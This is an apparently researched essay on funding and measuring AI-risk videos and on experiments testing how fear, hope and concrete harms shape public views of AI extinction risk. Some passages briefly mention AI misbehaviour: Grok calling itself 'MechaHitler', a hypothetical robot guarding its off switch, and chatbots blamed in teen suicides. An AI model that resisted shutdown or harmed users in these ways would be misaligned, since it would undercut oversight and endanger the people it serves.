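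*What AI safely topics are missing from the mainstream media* (2026) describes a fund that gives documentary makers $8,000 for early research. That is about a sixth of what AI in Context spent on its first long video, excluding pay for its own staff. One reviewer dismissed the feature documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* as promotional hype, according to a summary on the aggregator FeedBagel. No figures have turned up on how the film affected its audience.

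### Two videos by AI in Context

The best public figures on costs and results are in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* by Chana Messinger (2025), who runs video at 80,000 Hours. In the first video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (July 2025), Floyd takes viewers through the AI 2027 scenario. The second is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had started calling itself "MechaHitler".

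| | "AI 2027" | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

(Dividing the second video's cost by its hours gives closer to $0.42.) Most of the cost is the team's estimate of the value of its own time. The first video took about $50,000 in crew, studio and other direct expenses, plus about 450 hours of staff time. A few months earlier, the team had put the total at $126,000, with almost the same direct costs. The difference hardly matters here, since the lower total still gives 9 cents an hour.

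The two videos cost about the same, and on these totals the average view of either lasted a little over nine minutes. So the first was cheaper per hour of viewing almost entirely because three times as many people watched it. Messinger isn't sure why. She suggests that "AI 2027" is a story, so people want to know what happens next, while the second video trails off instead of building to an emotional climax. She also suggests that a new channel is less exciting the second time, and that people shared the first video more. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4% of its traffic, compared with 1.1% for "MechaHitler". The scenario itself may have been the biggest draw, because a BBC video about AI 2027 was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's video about it did eight times as well as her average.

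The story explanation fits the figures least well. People watched a smaller share of "AI 2027", when they should have watched a larger share if a plot keeps people watching. The story might still have helped by giving people something easy to recommend.

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With 50,000 views of the same length, an hour of watching would have cost about $20 instead of 11 cents. Anyone considering funding a similar video should therefore treat 11 cents as the cost per hour of watching for a hit. Both videos were hits, which is a good record, but two videos are a small sample.

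### Does it make an argument?

Matt Reardon's main criticism of the "AI 2027" video was that it doesn't make an argument. He thought "MechaHitler" did this better. Several commenters on the "AI 2027" video objected that language models are only prediction tools and can't become superintelligent. A story in which they do become superintelligent gives these viewers no reason to reconsider, since they already know what people who worry about AI think will happen.

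Another critic wanted the video to include the caveats that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses and that many AI experts disagree with it. One person who showed it to friends reported that they dismissed the channel as more AI doom. Still, 97.3% of the viewers who pressed like or dislike pressed like. That figure leaves out everyone who pressed neither, and YouTube had picked most of those who did press a button as likely to enjoy the video.

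Reardon's complaint is fair, but an argument would not necessarily have done more good. The reasoning in "MechaHitler" is more careful, but the video reached under a third as many people. A video could reasonably aim only to make viewers curious enough to look for the argument elsewhere. Its producer would then need to know how many of them did.

### Minutes per dollar

Charities that work on global health compare projects by the years of healthy life they buy per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to do something similar for YouTube channels. (GiveWell is a group that publishes such comparisons for health charities.) Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

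Views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × message quality

They divide this by the cost in dollars, counting any unpaid work by the creators at market value and subtracting any advertising income.

The first three terms give the total minutes watched, and the other three are judgments. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for someone with more influence, up to perhaps a billion for an audience of only the American president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average Robert Miles video. A video has a fidelity of one third if you would trade three minutes of people watching it for one minute of them watching Miles. Message quality runs from −1, for a message to do the opposite of what you want, to 1, for a message to do exactly what you want.

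A commenter worked through a simple example, the short film *Writing Doom*, without the three judgments. The film is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or about 4.6 million minutes, watching. The commenter had no budget for the film, so he used the $20,000 prize it won, which gives 228 viewer minutes per dollar. But the prize isn't what the film cost to make. If making it took $60,000 of money and unpaid work, the result is 76 viewer minutes per dollar.

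Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and advertising existing videos on YouTube about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 if you give its mostly American audience triple weight. The channels therefore look much more efficient than buying attention directly, if you accept the weights.

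Mox, which went on to host Frame, used a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to promote a fellowship for twenty new creators. Chen co-founded Frame, so he had an interest in the result. More importantly, the figure comes from channels that had already succeeded. It leaves out creators who quit after a few little-watched videos, as some of the twenty presumably would have.

### How the weights decide the winner

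Michaël Trazzi, who hosts a podcast about AI and posts short clips on TikTok, objected to his scores, partly because of the data. His own count of the minutes people spent watching the clips was about ten times Abramovitch's estimate. This raised the clips from 18 viewer minutes per dollar to about 160. Miles had about 32 in the original estimate, so on minutes alone the clips were five times as cost-effective.

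The weights reverse this. Abramovitch gave Miles's videos a combined weight of 12 and the clips a weight of 0.1. Trazzi thought the clips deserved about 1. He also thought it was too much to value Miles's audience at 12 when Rational Animations' audience got only 4. The last row of this table shows what happens if the clips get Trazzi's weight and Miles's audience gets the same 4:

| | Robert Miles | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
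|---|---|---|
| Viewer minutes per dollar | 32 | 160 |
| With weights of 12 and 0.1 | 379 | 16 |
| With weights of 4 and 1 | 126 | 160 |

Depending on the weights used, Miles's videos come out as either 24 times better than the clips or somewhat worse, even though viewing time doesn't change. Trazzi's own weight was no more reliable. He first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved it when he noticed that a respected podcast had only 0.5.

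Abramovitch had a reason for the 12. He asked about 50 people, most of them at a shared workspace and a social evening in the San Francisco area, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi replied that people think of Miles because he was the first to make such videos. Both can be right. People who hang around AI events in San Francisco are a good group to ask if the aim is to recruit researchers, but their answers are almost no use if the aim is to persuade voters. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, a preference that reflects his goal rather than the quality of the videos. He also published the spreadsheet so that people with other goals could enter their own weights.

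Even without the weights, the ranking depends on what you count. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought the formula overrates long videos, because the first minute someone watches probably matters far more than the hundredth. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7. When he ranked them by the geometric mean of views and minutes, AI in Context came first and the clips fifth.

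Abramovitch answered by asking when anyone had last done something because of a video under a minute long. But people who sit through a 100-minute podcast were probably interested already, so they would be more likely to act anyway. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, had better evidence for the same side. Advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones, and they have a financial stake in whether viewers respond. However, they want viewers to buy something, which may take less thought than changing your mind about AI.

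### Bought views and missing costs

Trazzi also pointed out that some podcasts pay YouTube to promote their episodes. Suppose a podcaster buys views of a two-hour episode for 3 cents each, and most of these viewers leave after 15 seconds. When creators hadn't sent in their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched a third of each video. Their formula would therefore count 40 minutes per view, or more than 1,300 minutes per dollar, when the real figure is about 8 minutes per dollar.

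Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes advertising, and that he used creators' own watch times when he had them. Accurate watch times do remove this particular error. Chen added that advertising can be a reasonable way to reach people who have never heard of AI safety, but he agreed that it tends to reach less interested people. The formula could account for this with a lower audience weight, which would also have to be chosen by judgment.

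Costs are just as uncertain. Abramovitch put Miles's total at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, though he got this figure from an AI research tool because he hadn't kept track. He also raised the count of viewer minutes from 32 million to about 144 million, mostly by adding his appearances on Computerphile. With both changes, he gets about 480 minutes per dollar instead of 32. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the salary Miles gave up while he worked for little or nothing. If the cost stays at $1 million, the result is about 144 minutes per dollar, although Computerphile presumably spent something on its videos with Miles.

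Subtracting advertising income from a channel's costs can also make the channel look far more cost-effective when its audience hasn't changed. A channel that costs $100,000 a year and earns $90,000 has a net cost of $10,000. If its income rises to $99,000, its net cost falls to $1,000, and it becomes ten times as cost-effective under the formula. Abramovitch acknowledged that one podcast with large sponsorships "somewhat breaks" his formulas. A channel that pays for itself is still good news for a donor, but mainly because the donor can spend the money on something else.

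### What did the viewers do next?

One commenter said that measuring viewer minutes is like counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases they prevent. Abramovitch more or less agreed, saying he really wants the money to get people to think, change careers, protest and write to government, and that watching time is an imperfect stand-in for these. He didn't think the post should cause large shifts in funding, and Chen defended it by saying that it's good to have some made-up numbers.

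View counts can be a very poor guide to how many viewers act. Siliconversations, a small animation channel, made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one email for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI worked on with Rational Animations got about 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails, which is less than one for every 700 views. Trazzi, who made the comparison, proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

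That would be an improvement if every video were meant to generate emails. But the people who sent them may have already been worried about AI, in which case the video prompted them to act but didn't create new concern. The Rational Animations video may have persuaded many people who never wrote to anyone. A campaign probably needs some videos that persuade people and others that get them to act, and counting emails only measures how well the second kind works.

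AI in Context put its suggestions for viewers at the end of the "AI 2027" video. People watched 29% of the video on average, so at most 29% of views can have covered the whole video. In a comment under her retrospective, Messinger said the team hadn't settled on a final measure of success, so it didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to answer it within about six months. No later survey of its viewers, and no randomised test of its videos, has turned up.

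Meanwhile the team had to guess how much an hour of video was worth, and Messinger put it at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. People who watch a video are less likely to be the ones 80,000 Hours most wants to reach, and they are probably paying less attention, but they probably wouldn't have found 80,000 Hours by themselves. For "AI 2027", the equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between 33 cents and $33. Messinger says that even the worst case compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. This is reassuring if those programmes work and an hour of video isn't worth less than a three-hundredth of a reading hour.

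*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* asked people the same questions before and after they saw an article or video clip about AI risk. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group that uses this method, says that an average of 22% of people changed their minds and stayed persuaded. He multiplies this rate by the estimated audiences of the group's media work to get 1.8 million people. The surveys had no control group, and the audience estimates come mostly from newspaper circulation. Circulation counts everyone who could have read an article, whereas the people surveyed were given one.

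In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, a Berkeley student asked for $14,800 to test the viewer-minute formula by holding eight watch parties of ten people each and recording what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. No results have turned up from this either. Eighty people watching together in Berkeley would be weak evidence of how nine million respond when watching alone, but a better test needn't cost much more. Paying 1,000 people $15 each to watch either "AI 2027" or an unrelated film would cost less than a tenth as much as the video, and it would probably detect an effect of 0.2 SD.

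### Would an article have done as well?

Experiments on other subjects suggest that video is little more persuasive than text with the same content. In two large randomised experiments in 2021, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues compared political information on video with the same information in writing (*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*). People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video was only slightly better at changing their attitudes or intentions. *Let's Get Reel*, a preprint about foreign policy, found that an AI-generated video changed people's views no more than a long written version did, and slightly less than text with pictures.

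Video's advantage in making people believe that something happened could help a video about Grok calling itself MechaHitler, which it really did. That advantage is less obviously useful for "AI 2027", because the events in it haven't happened.

If the results hold for AI risk, a video should persuade each viewer about as well as a decent article would persuade each reader. The video is worth its $160,000 if it reaches millions of people who would never have opened the article. If it reaches only the 15,000 to 50,000 people that AI in Context originally expected, the article is probably the better buy.

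## What happens when people are told that AI could cause extinction?

Someone making a video about AI can say outright that AI could kill everyone, or leave the worst outcome to the viewer's imagination. Campaigners who favor saying it outright hope that frightened viewers will want action, while critics expect those viewers to laugh, despair or stop watching. Psychologists have studied how people respond to frightening warnings for more than seventy years, mostly using warnings about smoking, disease and tooth decay, but only a few researchers have tested warnings about AI.

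### When frightening people works

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by making them afraid of a threat. According to a well-known theory that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people who receive one first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the proposed response would work and whether they could do it. Researchers call the belief that a response would work perceived efficacy. People with this belief deal with the danger, while people without it deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

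For example, a smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may call a helpline if he thinks it could help him quit, but he may just turn the packet over if he has already tried to quit six times.

Fear can also change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more convinced that vaccination was important, but no more likely to get vaccinated. Students were more likely to get vaccinated if their booklet also included a map showing the campus health centre and asked them to plan a visit. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those who got only the warning.

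The evidence for the theory's prediction about avoidance is weaker. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies of fear appeals and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. Messages that also told people how to respond worked better, but messages without that advice didn't backfire.

Extinction from AI is an unusually hard case for a fear appeal. No threat could be more severe, but many people find it unlikely, and they can't protect themselves from it with an injection. A worried person can write to a politician, join a protest or donate money, but each of these helps only if many other people do the same and governments then act. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that people who accept the risk should talk about it in ways that make collective action easier, rather than make it seem pointless.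 However, Americans' reaction to *The Day After* suggests that despair doesn't always stop people from wanting to act.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared a frightening message about AI with a hopeful one. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that read about how AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One version of the article covered only the risks, another described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third covered the risks first and then the efforts. Several of her questions came from 2023 polls.

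The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. But they found the article less credible than readers found the other articles, and this seems to have limited its effect. That fits the first step of the theory, that people must believe in a threat before it can frighten them.

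Roniger also asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for this, and the differences between them weren't significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations about three times in four, so one article may still have raised support slightly more than the others. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently in part because they found it more credible and thought regulation would work. Readers who felt more afraid were also more supportive. The mixed article had no detectable advantage, although the theory predicted it would do best because it gave people both a threat and a reason to think something could be done about it.

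The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, while people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense, since someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop. Campaigners for a pause might therefore need a different article from campaigners for a regulator.

These results are less certain than the large sample suggests. Roniger wrote only one article for each emotion, and she acknowledges that the articles differed in other ways. The hopeful article, for instance, described safety work that the frightening one left out, and that information may have mattered more than the feeling. She also randomised which article people read but not which emotions they felt, so people who felt afraid and wanted a pause may have been inclined towards both before reading. She tested many outcomes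 without firm hypotheses and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

### Doomsday, with a comprehension test

Hou and colleagues gave 97 readers what they called the "Doomsday" packet, a blunter set of excerpts about catastrophic risk. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers counted only people who passed a reading test, so we know these readers paid attention, which most people who come across such an article online probably don't.

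Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. On whether AI is good or bad for society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if readers' views had changed than if they hadn't. On confidence in safety testing, they were 37 times more likely. These numbers show how strong the evidence is that the answers changed, but not how large the changes were.

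The fall in confidence is less certain than a factor of 37 suggests. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If people tended to answer the second set more gloomily, confidence would appear to fall even if the articles had no effect. The question about society was the same both times, so that result doesn't have this problem.

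The evidence favoured little or no change in how far readers expected AI to replace human workers, and in how much they blamed users or developers when AI caused harm. It was inconclusive on whether their views about losing control of AI changed.

The reading may also have made people think of AI as more human. Each person described a conversation between someone and a chatbot before and after the reading, and the later descriptions contained more words that treated the chatbot as a person. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, which is weak by the usual standards. If the effect is real, it is a concern for anyone who wants to use the coffee robot to explain misalignment.

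### What a gloomy article does to trust

In May 2024, a team with funding from Georgia State University ran a much larger experiment on 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harms of AI, including serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who never learn to write. Others read a positive article on the same topics, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The negative article tested the effect of a one-sided warning, though not one about extinction. The table shows the effects relative to the control group, in points on seven-point scales.

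| | Gloomy article | Cheerful article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | no significant effect |
| Trust in science to solve problems | −0.22 | no significant effect |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | +0.31 | no significant effect |

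(The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying mistake.)

The gloomy article changed opinions of AI two to three times as much as the cheerful one did. It also reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it raised support for regulating it. This may be partly because many people already thought regulation was important and couldn't move much further up the scale. But we would also expect this result if the article told people about a danger without giving them any reason to think the government could do something about it.

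The loss of trust in science is awkward for people who warn about AI, because they often ask the public to believe scientists. The loss was small, though. People were also asked whether science solves problems or creates new ones, so those who became more doubtful didn't necessarily think scientists are wrong about AI.

The comparison with the control group has one flaw. The team removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but this cutoff couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. The people who remained in the other groups may therefore have been more careful readers than those in the control group.

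An extinction warning can also be too short to have much effect. In an earlier study, Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues told people in a single sentence that some say AI brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity. Afterwards, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message and 59% of people who read a sentence about social progress. The researchers also showed some people pictures of menacing film robots. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences.

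Readers of all these messages could picture a harm only in general terms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but readers found those about an identifiable victim more vivid, and these stories raised concern significantly more than those built on statistics. This is a problem for extinction messages, which are about the deaths of eight billion people and usually don't name any of them.

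Three experiments with 10,800 people found that extinction messages did not distract them from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Critics commonly object that such messages do. Hoes said in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. However, the experiments measured what people worried about, and legislators and journalists could still be distracted because their time is limited.

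### An evening with Nate Soares

Kestin and Soares found that estimates rose by about six points after Soares's Harvard talk, mostly because of people who were fairly new to the subject. The 15 who had heard a little about it before raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Estimates rose by 10 points among those who were moderately familiar with it and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal, but fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts.

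Before the talk, people's estimates didn't differ significantly by familiarity, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. They may have moved further because the arguments were new to them, whereas the experts had already taken them into account. Or the experts may have noticed weaknesses in the arguments. Kestin, who moderated the discussion, raised objections with Soares, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate such objections.

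The figure for the experts is very fragile. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The whole 4-point fall comes from the two experts who lowered their estimates, probably by one range each. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, so listeners who found Soares unconvincing may have been more inclined to call themselves experts. That would produce the same pattern even if expertise made no difference.

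Missing answers are another problem. About 180 people attended and 129 filled in the first survey, but 40 of those can't be matched to a second one. If people who disliked the talk left early or skipped the second survey, the true rise was smaller. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the survey, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

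People also became more confident, and newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. This is only partly good, because an hour gives people enough time to hear an argument properly but not to learn what its best critics think of it.

The audience was not typical even of Harvard. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. After the talk, agreement rose to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Very few doubters came, so these results don't show how the talk would have affected them.

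### Why people say no

In the first survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories, with some comments fitting more than one.

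| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was often to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. People who think this could still support strict rules for AI, and some of those who disagreed with the statement said that AI should be monitored or used carefully. Mentioning nuclear war shows the scale of what the signatories fear, but it also gives readers something else to disagree with. Many people said that climate change was more urgent, and those younger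 than the median age of 30 were much more likely than the others to put other problems first (43.3% against 27.8%). Campaigners who expect young people to be allies may find that many already care more about another cause.

People who said that AI isn't a threat yet usually didn't explain why that meant they could ignore it for now. One pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Of all the objections in these comments from 2023, this is the one that better AI systems are most likely to have weakened. But a listener who no longer says "not yet" may still need to hear why people have to prepare in advance.

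Relatively few objectors gave reasons that a technical explanation is designed to answer. The categories about control, ability and bodies together made up less than 15% of objectors. One person couldn't see why nobody could just shut the computer off, which the story of the coffee robot addresses, and others thought that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do. Some of those who simply said that AI won't cause extinction may have had the same reasons without giving them. Even so, explaining why people might not be able to switch an AI off won't answer the many objectors who think climate change matters more.

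Only about ten of the survey's 342 objectors mentioned science fiction, and just two said that AI has no body. Kelsey Piper feared that science fiction makes people find AI risk ridiculous, but these results suggest that *The Terminator* isn't a major obstacle with the general public. They may not apply to engineers or officials.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people aren't always right about their own reasons. Someone who finds the idea absurd may write "climate change" as their reason because it sounds more thoughtful, and a campaigner who answered that objection would get a different one. The sample came from a paid online panel, and the researchers didn't weight it to match the population.

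### How many people already believe it?

The 59% agreement recorded in 2023 is a poor guide to opinion now, and I found no later national poll with the same wording. More recent polls use different questions, and wording greatly affects the answers.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults about the same danger for Politico. According to *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Blaze, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes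 as about two-thirds. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, only 27% said extinction because of AI was likely.

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could be concerned about it and call the risk moderate, but she wouldn't call it likely. The three figures can all be right, and they don't show that belief rose sharply over the summer. Opinion may also have changed, since the September polls followed public warnings from current and former Anthropic employees and a call from the company's chief executive to slow AI development.

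Fewer people wanted a pause than saw a danger. In the Politico poll, 48% supported pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The two parties' voters were equally likely to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity (17% each), but 58% of voters on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% on the right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped.

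Jain's poll also shows little connection between believing AI will cause extinction and making AI a priority. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and did. So more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely were more concerned about at least two other issues, and most of the 6% must have had some other reason for caring about AI.

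If new believers behaved like existing ones, a campaign that raised belief in likely extinction from 27% to 37% would add less than one percentage point to the share of voters who put AI among their top two issues. The effect might be larger, since people who change their minds after a campaign may care more than people who have vaguely expected doom for years. But if the organizers measured only belief, the campaign would look very successful in either case.

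### After the survey

Roniger, Hou and colleagues, the Georgia State team, and Kestin and Soares all asked about people's opinions in the same session as the message and never asked again, so their studies don't show whether any change lasted. Over the following week, most of what those people heard about AI would not have been about extinction. Fear usually passes quickly, but a changed belief can outlast it, especially if the person has learned a reason for the belief. AI Impacts' small test with counterarguments suggests that a warning that works on its own could lose its effect as soon as somebody answers it.

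There is even less evidence about action. Roniger came closest to measuring it by asking whether people intended to look for more information about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months. Both the frightening and the hopeful article strengthened these intentions slightly compared with the control group. Nobody checked whether the conversations took place, and intentions don't always lead to action. The Yale students agreed that vaccination was important but didn't go to get vaccinated.

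Researchers could easily check this by ending each article with a link to a petition or a form for writing to a representative, and counting how many people in each group used it. They could also give half of each group the representative's name, a specific bill and ten minutes set aside to write, which would serve the same purpose as the map to the health centre in the tetanus study. If the results resemble those of the tetanus study, this practical help would produce more letters than making the article more frightening.

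## Do nearer harms and real incidents persuade better?

A campaigner who wants people to write to their representatives about AI could warn them about their jobs or their children, or describe something an AI system has already done, instead of telling them that AI could kill everyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for this approach. They think the risk of extinction is real and want governments to reduce it, but they argue that three years of warnings about it have failed to produce a mass movement. All four work in advocacy or communications, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They know the practical problem well, but they also have a strategy to promote.

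### Why people might not listen

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

One reason warnings of extinction may fail to persuade is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Someone who reads "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore notice the message and then find a reason to dismiss it.

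The experiments behind this theory mostly tested reactions other than refusing to believe a warning. In the best-known one, from a 1989 paper that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, judges set a much higher bail for a woman accused of prostitution if they had first answered questions about their own death. In Many Labs 4 (2022), 21 laboratories tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments and found no effect, which casts some doubt on the theory itself.

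Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples fit this reason badly. They cite *The Day After*, which had an enormous audience, as a film that made people care more about nuclear war. They say it succeeded because viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This may explain why the danger felt real, but those are memories of mass death, which should have put viewers off. They also recommend the theme of children, which has the same problem, because members of their focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose families blame chatbots for their suicides.

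Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have shown this many times, even among educated people. If something doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. Someone who expects growth to add the same amount every year would guess 22-fold after three years, and would find a scenario like *AI 2027* absurd.

This could explain why about a fifth of those who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction told Rethink Priorities that AI isn't a threat yet. But it explains only why people think the danger is far off. The example of the coffee robot guarding its off switch doesn't depend on how fast the technology improves. A warning that AI will soon take most office jobs does depend on rapid progress, yet people found messages about jobs the most compelling. The bias also hasn't stopped people from wanting AI to slow down. In a May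 2026 poll, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The last reason is that people engage most with what touches their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues base this on the self-reference effect, a finding about memory. In the original 1977 experiment, people remembered adjectives better if they had first decided whether each one described them. This doesn't show that personal relevance makes a warning more persuasive, because people can remember a warning without believing it.

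Newer evidence supports this reason better. In *The As-If Machine*, personal stories made both satellite security and science funding feel closer, but changed attitudes much more on satellites. Relevance to the listener's own life probably helps, but some listeners can feel that an issue concerns them without changing their opinion.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but stayed low throughout. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped each time the press covered a death, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until Raine's case was in the news. This suggests that the deaths got people interested in regulation after the warnings had failed to. However, press coverage influences what people search for, and people worried about losing control of AI could search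 for many terms other than "AI extinction". The graphs also don't show whether the same people searched for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation".

### What 1,063 Americans chose

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

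They used MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst of a few messages. Each respondent answered 15 questions, which each showed four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A respondent therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. The advantage over asking for ratings is that someone who would call all 18 messages "very convincing" has to choose between them.

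Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk ranked last.

The abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is slightly too strong. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Older people responded most to messages about jobs and children, even though many respondents over 65 are presumably retired with grown-up children. People aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality. These preferences don't follow self-interest very closely, which counts slightly against the idea that people engage with what affects them personally.

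A single message can strongly affect a theme's score. One of the three mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. With three messages per theme, the gap between jobs and extinction is more reliable than the exact order of the themes in between. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, which makes it less likely that jobs came first because of one clever sentence.

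The weapons theme also complicates their explanation. Messages about weapons did better than messages about inequality, even though most people see inequality every day and hardly anyone has experienced anything like an AI-assisted pandemic that could kill millions. People may find a catastrophe easier to take seriously when they can picture the weapon.

### A ranking doesn't show who changed their mind

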